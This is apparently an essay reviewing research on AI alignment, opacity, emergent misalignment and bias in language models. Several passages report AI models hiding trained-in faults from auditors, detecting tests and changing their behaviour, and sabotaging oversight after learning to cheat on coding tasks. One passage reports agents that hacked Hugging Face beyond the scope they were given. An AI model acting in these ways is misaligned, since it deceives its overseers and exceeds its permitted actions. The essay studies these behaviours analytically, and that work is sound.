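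Tools that examined or altered the models' internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were fairly easy to audit, but the investigator did slightly worse with them on the models trained most strongly not to confess. One tool meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

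Looking inside the models sometimes helped. On one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of sixteen runs with chat alone. When it could also use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can label, it succeeded in eight. But with tools that work from outside the model, it succeeded in fifteen.

This evidence is too limited to show that interpretability adds little. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025 in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They also expect better investigators to make better use of the tools. All these games involve faults that researchers planted with narrow extra training, so the results may not apply to faults that arise by accident.

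The bank's network is merely complicated, whereas researchers trained the models in these games to conceal what they do. Developers usually want a model to answer truthfully about its behaviour, so a model that denies its habits fails them, partly by keeping them ignorant. This is the best case for calling opacity itself a misalignment. Rost adds that some recent models detect tests and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Burrell's remedies were not designed for this kind of opacity.

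### What companies disclose

Most people cannot run an audit, so they depend on what AI companies choose to publish. A company can keep even a simple model secret, and being open about a model doesn't mean that anyone understands it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this institutional kind of opacity. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main general-purpose models, including training data, computing power, risks and uses. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored thirteen companies and found an average of about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data, their models' risks or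 what they do to reduce those risks.

Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that the fall in the average should be read with caution, because the 2025 edition changed its criteria and added new companies. But most of the companies in both editions also lost points. Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14, though Amazon lost only 2. Some of the fall certainly reflected a real loss of transparency. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

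A high score does not show that a company's models treat people well. IBM could disclose far more than Midjourney and still have the more biased model. But disclosure affects whether outsiders can detect that bias. Wan and colleagues report that only some companies let outside evaluators assess their models before release, and that none adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it uses to evaluate its models. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a model passed a test because it had learned the skill or had already seen the questions.

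Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it fully transparent either. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all published the weights of their main models, yet averaged only 30 on the index. Anyone with the right equipment can inspect every weight and still not know what data the companies trained the models on. But a bank that builds a loan system on one of these models can at least test the system on a few thousand invented applications before using it on real ones.

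## Is misalignment one problem or many context-specific ones?

Suppose the bank's tests show that its loan system treats applicants fairly. An employer may use the same underlying model to screen job applications, and a hospital may use it to sort emergency patients. If misalignment is a single defect, the employer and the hospital should be able to learn a good deal about their own systems from the bank's results, but if it is many problems, they may both have to test their own systems from scratch.

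### Aligned enough, for whom and at what cost?

LaCroix argues that "the value alignment problem" refers to a class of problems, and that improving alignment for one group may harm another. Because he treats alignment as relative to somebody and a matter of degree, he calls it a "category mistake" to speak of solving the problem. He considers it incoherent to speak of a sufficiently complex system as completely aligned, for everyone and on all three of his axes.

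He supports this by arguing that "human values" are too vague to serve as a system's objectives. The more people a system has to serve, the fewer values they all share, and with enough people, only abstractions such as justice and welfare remain. If a bank tells its engineers only that a model must be just, they still don't know which error rates to equalise.

This is a good reason to doubt that any widely used system could satisfy everyone, but it doesn't show that complete alignment is incoherent. A holiday that suits all forty members of a family may be impossible to arrange, but everyone understands what it would be. A class of problems can also have a general solution, as quadratic equations do. Whether alignment problems have one depends on how much they have in common.

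One possible general solution is a fair process for choosing the principles an AI system should follow. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling suggested in 2025 that people who disagree about values might still agree on such a process. LaCroix replies that imperfect proxies and missing information would remain even if they did, and that powerful people would have more influence over any real process. Großmann finds Gabriel and Keeling's suggestion more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but thinks it moves the difficulty to deciding what makes a process fair.

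Many alignment researchers don't specify whose values they mean. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers that build on four well-known works about training AI models with human feedback and similar methods. They found that 91% of the papers did not refer to a specific group whose values a system should follow. While 90% treated values as measurable, 79% neither defined nor described them. The percentages are rough, since the readers agreed only about 80% of the time on whether a paper stated whose values it meant.

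### The scaling hypothesis

LaCroix's scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI is that alignment gets harder as models become more general, as companies deploy them in more settings, and as the people they affect become more diverse. A credit model predicts one thing about one kind of applicant, while a chatbot may give advice about mortgages, rashes and school essays, in countries with different laws, to people who disagree about what good advice is. LaCroix expects this growth to make systems harder to understand and to create more conflicts among the people they should serve. He presents this as a claim about how his axes interact, not as a theorem.

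He contrasts this with AlphaFold, whose success he attributes partly to its narrowness. He predicts that as systems become less like AlphaFold and more like a general-purpose assistant, alignment becomes less a technical problem and more a social one.

But AlphaFold differs from a chatbot in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. COMPAS is also narrow, yet people still disagree about what would make its scores fair. AlphaFold may have been easy to align mainly because its aim was precise and uncontested. Generality may even help avoid the King Midas problem, since a model trained on a vast range of text is often better than a narrow program at working out what a person means. LaCroix could accept this and still be right if opacity and conflict grow faster than understanding improves, but he doesn't measure either.

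### Can anyone measure alignment?

LaCroix doubts that a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, could measure alignment on complex tasks, even if it is measured separately in each context. To score how far a model's objective departs from the true one, people need a formal statement of the true objective, and they used a proxy because they had no such statement. If they could reliably measure the gap, they could build a better proxy. He concludes that people cannot, even in principle, measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, so they have to decide whether to deploy a system by weighing the possible harms and benefits under uncertainty.

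This conclusion is too strong. Obermeyer and colleagues had no complete measure of medical need, but they used rough measures to show that cost was a poor proxy and to find a better one. LaCroix himself wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, which requires at least a rough comparison of how aligned systems are.

A weaker version of LaCroix's argument seems right. Every benchmark is a proxy, so a model can do well on it and still fail at something nobody thought to measure. LaCroix also points out that once one type of model does well on a popular benchmark, researchers have more reason to keep improving that type, and the choices behind the benchmark come to seem natural.

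### Norms for different roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a different argument for a context-specific view. They propose that the people concerned negotiate norms suited to an AI system's social role, and that the system be aligned with those norms instead of with anyone's preferences. A tutor who gives a pupil every answer the pupil asks for may satisfy the pupil's preferences and still be a bad tutor.

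Joel Leibo and colleagues make a similar point in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). People behave differently with friends than at the office, and likewise a remark that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent.

However, roles can be unjust. If loan officers avoided one district for decades, a model that perfectly followed their customs would keep avoiding it. The requirement to negotiate the norms with everyone concerned is meant to prevent this, but it is again difficult to find a fair process.

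Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a model's output is safe often depends on facts the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email could be ordinary marketing or part of a scam. Even if everyone applied the same standard everywhere, the email's effects would still depend on who sends it and where its links lead. Their argument concerns the limits of what anyone can learn by testing a model alone, while Zhi-Xuan's and Leibo's arguments concern what the tests should look for.

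### Aligned parts and misaligned wholes

Systems that each suit their own setting may still cause trouble together. Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that individually aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. For example, five hospitals might each use a model to send patients with minor injuries to whichever nearby clinic has the shortest queue. If all five models receive the same figures at nine o'clock, they send everyone to the same clinic, where the patients wait six hours even though each model did what its hospital wanted.

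Großmann cites several recent experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of several agents, using models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but worse at following the ethical principles. In another, De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion.

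He admits that these studies use different notions of alignment, and that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies give more support to the claim that safety training may not carry over from one agent to a group than to the claim that perfectly aligned parts can make a misaligned whole. The clinic example shows that such a whole is possible, but only if we judge each model by its own hospital's wishes. If the standard for each model included everyone's waiting time, given what the other models would do, we could say that each of the five was misaligned.

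Großmann's practical conclusion doesn't depend on settling that. He says people have to establish alignment again at each level, from single models to groups of models to the societies that use them. For example, a hospital that has tested its own model still has to ask which models other hospitals are using.

### One mistake in many places

One reason to treat misalignment as a single problem is that the same mistake recurs in different systems. The boat's score in CoastRunners, the hospital's predicted costs and the policing software's arrest counts were all measurable quantities that diverged from what people wanted.

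Großmann denies that anyone can solve alignment in general, but he finds this difficulty in many training methods besides RLHF. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model, can fail if its implicit objective misrepresents their preferences. Researchers have found related failures even without further training, when a system writes several answers and picks the highest-scoring one.

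But failures with the same mechanism may need different remedies. Counting chronic conditions improved the hospital's algorithm but wouldn't fix the boat's behavior. Some failures, such as the pension case and the conflict between fairness criteria, don't involve a poor proxy.

### Training on bad code

General-purpose models provide a different reason to think of misalignment as one problem, because the same model serves many purposes and may carry a fault from one to another. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity.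 Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the model was fine-tuned on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the effect. One hypothesis is that a model trained to slip security holes into code for unsuspecting users learns to act like the sort of character who would do that, and such a character also gives bad advice about other things.

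Other researchers have produced the effect in different ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after training on deliberately bad advice in several fields, but none after training on good advice in the same fields. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers tried to protect models by changing their initial training data, but all four models still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets.

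*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers the most direct evidence of a common cause. It found a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that were common to fine-tuning on four unrelated subjects and existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never had the bad training raised its rate of misalignment to as much as 45.4%. If the result holds for other models, one repair could prevent failures in many settings.

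Emergent misalignment has limits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. When models instead learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since a fine-tuned model may answer some questions much worse than others.

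### Does bad code make a model discriminate?

Most of these experiments measure misalignment with a single rate, often the share of bad answers to the eight questions Betley and colleagues used. That rate doesn't show whether a model has become more biased, more deceptive or simply more abusive. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured eight behaviours separately, including discrimination, in eight models that they fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. They left out test questions from the subject of the training, so a model trained on insecure code got no credit or blame for its code. They calculated the change in each behaviour as

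Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A Δ of 0 means no change, and a Δ of 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time.

After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but discrimination rose by an average of 0.18. A change of that size would take a model from discriminating in 10% of its answers to about 26%. So training that had nothing to do with social groups apparently made the models more biased, and the usual test did not detect it.

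These results warrant caution because the researchers fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset and used language models for scoring. For most datasets, they could compare bad training with good training on the same questions, but they had no closely matched comparison for the insecure code. They measured discrimination by comparing the models' answers with reference answers, so some of the increase could come from models getting worse at answering questions, although separate ability tests suggest that this doesn't explain the results overall.

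Their other results partly support both views. The single rate was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall, which fits a common cause, but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the fine-tuning method altered less of its unusual architecture.

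None of the thirteen datasets was designed to teach discrimination, so the study doesn't show whether biased training data would make a model worse in unrelated ways.

### When acceptable data produce bias

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, made models biased without using any biased examples. A farmer can reasonably select animals by sex, since only hens lay eggs. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 such examples from farming and animal breeding, then asked them questions about people, including some about fairness at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before the training, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1% after it.

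This supports the context-specific view of standards, because the same method is sensible for choosing hens but unjust for choosing employees. Someone who checked the training examples one by one would have found nothing wrong with them.

The misalignment was also much narrower than in Betley's experiment. After the farming examples, the models gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions at most 1.8% of the time. Bakman and colleagues repeated the experiment with examples about sharing data and about physical danger, and found that the internal patterns behind the three failures were almost unrelated. Earlier work on emergent misalignment, by contrast, had found very similar patterns across different datasets.

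The researchers had a language model write both the training examples and the test questions, so the two sets resembled each other more than they might in ordinary use. In the data-sharing experiment, rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers also found a weaker version of the effect with Dolly, an existing public dataset. They picked out 391 examples that ask a model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more willing than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples to say which group of job applicants an employer should avoid.

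In the data-sharing experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably repair the models, but 50 good examples from the affected subject brought the failures down to their original level. Telling the models that appropriate behaviour depends on context helped a little with privacy and sometimes made the other failures worse. The cause was fairly general, since the models had carried a habit from one setting to another, but the remedy that worked was specific to the affected setting. Engineers can use it only if they know which setting will be affected.

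### One model in hiring and triage

Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, and a hospital uses the same model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. An applicant's age should make no difference for most jobs, but a patient's age should matter in the emergency room, because chest pain is more alarming in a man of 75 than in a man of 20. The model therefore can't do both tasks well by always ignoring age or always using it.

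The two systems could still fail for the same reason. If the model's developer trained it on thousands of medical cases in which age rightly mattered, the model might start to count age against job applicants. Bakman and colleagues tested similar pairs of settings, but not this one.

Some evidence suggests that general training affects models' hiring decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compares models before and after they are trained to follow instructions, and finds that this training made all three characteristics matter more. This doesn't necessarily mean worse treatment, since a model can favour a group as well as penalise it. The effect also differed between groups, which the paper traces partly to the models' training data. In the alignment data for Olmo-3, a family of models whose training data are public, disability was the characteristic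 mentioned least.

A developer who corrected this in the shared model might help every employer who uses it. But the hospital would still have to check how the correction affected its decisions, because a model trained to disregard disability may miss information a doctor needs.

Even within one setting, a model's behaviour may depend on how people ask. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven models with about 45,000 prompts. A model that refused to choose between castes for a leadership role might still associate upper castes with purity and lower castes with poor hygiene when filling in a blank in a sentence. An employer who asks a model directly whether it prefers one caste may therefore get a reassuring answer that is weak evidence of how it will summarise a hundred applications.

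So misalignment could have a few general causes even if its standards are local. LaCroix is right that nobody can certify the shared model as aligned without saying for what and for whom, but researchers can still look for one method that would make a model meet whichever standard applies. Similarly, a translator can learn to translate both contracts and poems, even though the approach that suits a contract would usually produce a bad translation of a poem. The disagreement is about whether such a method exists for AI, and the failure of Bakman's general instruction suggests that telling the model to pay attention to context won't be enough.

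### Is anything misaligned in every context?

If standards are local, there may be no behaviour that always counts as misalignment. Even deception is acceptable in poker, where people want a computer opponent to bluff. Writing insecure code is fine for a security course. Ignoring an order to shut down could also be right, if the system runs a ventilator and a visitor gave the order by pressing the wrong button.

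Universal failures are easier to find if we ask whom a system has failed instead of what it did. A system that acts against the wishes and interests of everyone concerned is misaligned no matter which of those people we take as the standard. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Großmann reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, characterised this as a misalignment incident. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted this, but if criminals had hired the agents to do it, the same actions would have been aligned with the criminals' wishes.

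Biased decisions seldom fail everyone. The hospital's cost algorithm failed the sickest Black patients, and arguably the hospital, but some healthier White patients got extra care because of it. A takeover that killed everybody would come much closer to failing everyone. This may be why researchers who worry mainly about takeover can spend less time on whose values matter, since the outcome they fear is bad by almost any values. An employer choosing a hiring model can't do the same, because the applicants it rejects and the ones it hires may want different things from the model.

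## Do methods from alignment, fairness and transparency research carry over to one another?

An employer who wants a hiring model to treat applicants fairly could borrow methods that alignment researchers developed for other purposes, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If bias really is an alignment problem, some of these methods should reduce it. If they do, that would be some evidence that biased answers and other unwanted answers have a common cause. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the bias might be a different sort of problem, or the engineers might have used a suitable method badly, for instance by never showing the raters an example of the bias they wanted to remove.

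### Insults

RLHF has done the most to reduce the kind of bias that is easiest to see. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and the model repeated prejudices from its training data. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, recall that a prompt like "Two Muslims walked into a" was enough to produce prejudiced text. They think this bias was the main reason nobody could have sold a product like ChatGPT to consumers before 2021, since GPT-3 could already write a passable homework essay. A couple of weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta released its Galactica model and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense.

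They think RLHF has "very substantially solved" the problem of models giving toxic answers to people who didn't ask for them. We would expect this if offensive output is an ordinary alignment problem. The original objective rewarded accurate prediction, people wanted something else, and training on their preferences removed most of the difference.

The claim covers only accidents. Users can still trick a chatbot into making racist remarks, as they did with ChatGPT in early 2023, and Narayanan and his co-authors think it silly to hold the developer responsible for that. They offer an assessment rather than an experiment, and give no rates from before and after RLHF. They are also concerned with a user who reads something offensive, but when a model marks down a job applicant, the applicant never sees its answer, and the employer who does see it may notice nothing wrong.

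### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests for this less visible kind of bias. The researchers gave twelve versions of five language models, including GPT-4, short texts in either African American English or Standardized American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". They then asked the models what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In one part of the study, they paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect, so that only the dialect differed.

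The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English. When sentencing defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for tweets in African American English and 22.8% for tweets in Standardized American English. These rates don't predict real verdicts or sentences, because a sensible court wouldn't decide a case on one tweet, but they show that dialect affected the models' choices.

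Hofmann and his co-authors tested the models on Appalachian English and on deliberately garbled text, and found that a general bias against unusual grammar or spelling could not adequately explain the results. Limited ability to process African American English doesn't seem to explain them either, since larger models processed it better but showed more prejudice against people who used it.

The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to see what the feedback had done. They scored the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5's adjectives averaged 1.05, significantly better than GPT-3's. When they presented only the dialect, GPT-3's adjectives averaged −1.15 and GPT-3.5's averaged −1.03, a difference that could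 easily be due to chance.

Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback widened the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap widened only because the open stereotypes improved, and the comparison doesn't show that the hidden ones became stronger.

Their explanation is that developers know about open racism and train against it, but few know about prejudice against a dialect. Common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike. If that is right, RLHF failed here because nobody had used it on this bias, and the result is not evidence that the bias is a different kind of problem.

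### Which word goes with which?

Other researchers have adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave a model a list of words and two labels, and told it to write one of the labels after each word. With the labels "girl" and "boy" and a list of fourteen school subjects, a typical answer from GPT-4 put "girl" beside seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" beside seven, five of them in the sciences. They scored such answers as

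bias = (share of the "girl" subjects that are humanities) + (share of the "boy" subjects that are sciences) − 1

which here is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 0 means the model favoured neither pairing, and 1 means it followed the stereotype every time.

GPT-4 had done very well on ordinary bias tests. When a question didn't give enough information to tell which of two people had done something, it correctly said so 98% of the time. But in the word test, Bai and her co-authors found that, on average across eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes showed stereotyped associations. On one list, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

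An association does no harm until it affects a decision, so the researchers also asked models to make decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. The models' decisions were less biased than their associations. These tasks also force a choice that a real employer could often avoid by interviewing both people for both jobs.

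All eight models had gone through RLHF, so the study can't show whether RLHF weakened or strengthened the associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B that differ only in whether Meta aligned them after their shared initial training. Some prompts asked how far the model agreed that "black" was related to something bad, such as a revolver. Others asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Alignment reduced biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the matching task, where an even-handed model would score about 50%, it raised them from 64.1% to 91.4%.

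Sun and his co-authors think the aligned model interprets "black" and "white" as colours, so it doesn't apply whatever it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. They tested this on a smaller Llama 3 model. They copied its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) from the matching task into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour with activations from the aligned model, and leaned slightly towards race with those from the unaligned version.

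They then tried to make the aligned model treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. Inserting activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" cut biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of the two words referred to race cut them to 42.4%. The fine-tuning also reduced bias in the model's answers to direct questions, though some of the fine-tuned versions failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time.

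The original result may not show bias against people. If the model treats "black" as a colour, matching it with "revolver" is not obviously a judgement about anybody. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model made the stereotyped match only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned somewhat the other way. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for a chatbot whose answers people read, but it is less useful for predicting how the model would treat an applicant called DeShawn.

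The unaligned model was not trained to follow instructions, so it may often have answered more or less at random, which would put its scores near 50% on both kinds of prompt. Some of the apparent increase in bias could therefore come from the aligned model being better at the task. The study also covers only one family of models and one pair of ambiguous words.

### Newer models and reasoning

Language models can now work through a problem before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated Bai's word test on newer models to see whether this reasoning helps. They used fifteen stereotypes that had shown a consistent bias in the original study and ran each test fifty times. These are the average scores:

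| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The associations persisted in all four families when the models answered directly, and reasoning greatly reduced them in two. The result for Claude is more informative than the one for OpenAI, because Apsel and Jones could switch reasoning on and off in the same Claude model, whereas they had to compare two different OpenAI models.

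The researchers tested whether reasoning weakens all of a model's associations, including harmless ones. They used words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear alongside pleasant and unpleasant words respectively. Reasoning didn't reduce these associations. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may instead bring in values the models learned from alignment training. That would fit Sun's explanation quite well, since the models would have learned to avoid stereotypes but would not always apply what they had learned. Results on the skin tone test, which uses words like "dark" and "light", changed least, perhaps because those words have many other meanings.

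There is a little more evidence that models can recognise these stereotypes when prompted. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations after being prompted to question its answer. But a lower score on the word test may not mean fairer treatment. Apsel and Jones warn that a reasoning model might do well on this task and still be biased in ways the task doesn't measure.

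*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied a medical version of the test to ten models in mid-2025, using word pairs such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" for patients of different races. All ten were biased overall, with an average score of 0.61 on race. Reasoning did not clearly help here either, as DeepSeek's reasoning model was not significantly less biased than its standard one. The more stereotyped a model's associations were, the more likely it was to make stereotyped decisions. For example, the researchers had a model pair the names Jeffery and Anna with words like "leader" and "timid", then asked it which of two surgeons with those names should take the "confident" role and which the "submissive" one.

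*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found biased associations in some models but not others, and cautions that neutral-looking answers don't prove a model is unbiased. Bai's main finding has therefore held up on many models from 2024 and 2025, though the results vary considerably. The same numbers may not apply to models released since.

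### Editing a model's representation of race

Some interpretability tools can change a model as well as examine it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) used one to reduce bias in simulated hiring. They had language models decide from real résumés whether to interview applicants. They changed only the details that signalled race or gender, usually the name, and compared how often each group got an interview.

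With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the differences were close to zero. The researchers then kept the warning but made the task more realistic by adding a description of the company from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11.

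These gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the reverse of what Bai and Hofmann had found. Karvonen and Marks wondered whether the models were responding to language about diversity on Meta's careers page, but the gaps were about as large after they removed that language. Alignment training may have overcorrected for older stereotypes, though their study doesn't test this.

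To remove the gaps, they first ran each model on matched texts about White and Black people and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations vary with race. They then found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model processed an application, they replaced its activations v with

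v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u measures how far the activations lie along the race direction. If texts about one group average 2 and texts about the other average 4, the midpoint is 3, and the edit sets v · u to 3 for every text. The researchers did the same for gender, throughout the model.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that didn't state the applicant's race but mentioned a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College, even though the researchers had found the race direction with entirely different texts. Most models lost little general ability. On a standard test of knowledge, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 percentage points, while the score of the worst affected model, Gemma-3 12B, fell by 3.7.

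Karvonen and Marks could edit only models whose weights are public. An employer who uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's website can't edit the model and would have to rely on OpenAI to do it. Reading the model's explanations wouldn't be a good substitute. The researchers found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of the 63 cases.

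Interpretability may thus help more with bias than with opacity. To make the edit, engineers have to find a direction that varies with race, but they don't have to discover why the model preferred one group. The edit would do little to help an applicant who wanted to know why the edited model had rejected her.

Sun and his co-authors reduced bias by making race more prominent inside a model, whereas Karvonen and Marks neutralised it. These findings don't conflict, because the models had different faults. Sun's aligned model interpreted a possibly racial word as a colour, so it didn't apply what it had learned about stereotypes. The hiring models detected the applicant's race, and this affected their decisions. Making race more prominent in them might have made them worse. An engineer would have to find out which fault a model had before choosing a remedy.

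The edit makes the model treat identical résumés almost identically, but it doesn't equalise interview rates or error rates between groups whose résumés differ. Fairness criteria can conflict, so somebody still has to decide whether identical treatment is the right criterion.

### Letting the public write the principles

Some developers train models on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. Whoever writes the list strongly influences the model, and fairness researchers have long wanted the people a system affects to have more say in it. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* describes two attempts to give them that say. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a constitution written by an online crowd. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented rules drawn from focus groups with people in marginalised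 communities in the US.

According to the centre's account, a model trained on the crowd's constitution did modestly better on bias benchmarks than one trained on a constitution that researchers wrote. This is encouraging, but the constitutions differed in what they said as well as who wrote them. If the improvement came from a rule against stereotyping that the crowd happened to include, researchers could copy the rule and probably get the same benefit without consulting anybody. There may still be good reasons to consult people, because they have a claim to be heard whether or not the benchmark scores improve.

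Judging by GPT-4's 98%, bias benchmarks are also a limited guide. Nathan Lambert told the workshop that researchers are still quite unsure how to interpret the results of fine-tuning. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society warns that public involvement during fine-tuning may come too late to remove biases a model acquired in its initial training. Hofmann's comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 supports that worry. But if reasoning reduces stereotypes by drawing on what Claude learned in later training, that training can do some good even when the original associations remain.

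At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell discussed the formal results about systems exploiting their proxies. Many people cite these results as a reason to take AI safety seriously, and he argued that they are also a reason to involve more people in development. A proxy leaves out whatever its designers overlooked. For example, a design team may not think to check how its hiring model treats employment gaps caused by illness if nobody on the team has had one.

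### Borrowed audits and shared tools

Most of the tests in this section came from research on how people discriminate against one another. In an experiment published in 2003, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers comparable résumés with typically Black or typically White names. Bai's hiring task and the résumé tests of Karvonen and Marks are based on this experiment. Hofmann took his method from sociolinguists, who play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners about the speakers.

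These methods carry over well because they treat the decision-maker as a black box. An outside auditor usually can't inspect a company's model, just as an economist can't observe an employer's reasoning. Models are also easier to audit than employers because a researcher can submit the same résumé a thousand times under different names without raising suspicion.

This borrowing has also shown that simpler audits can miss bias. The models Karvonen and Marks tested would have passed if the researchers had not added a careers page. Alignment researchers have a similar problem when a model behaves well in tests but badly in use, so they and fairness auditors both need test conditions that resemble real use.

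But two problems aren't necessarily the same because the same method works on both. Researchers have used edits much like those of Karvonen and Marks to make models more honest and to stop them from refusing requests, and nobody would conclude that dishonesty, refusal and racial bias are the same problem. The edits work because models often represent concepts, harmless as well as harmful, as directions in their activations.

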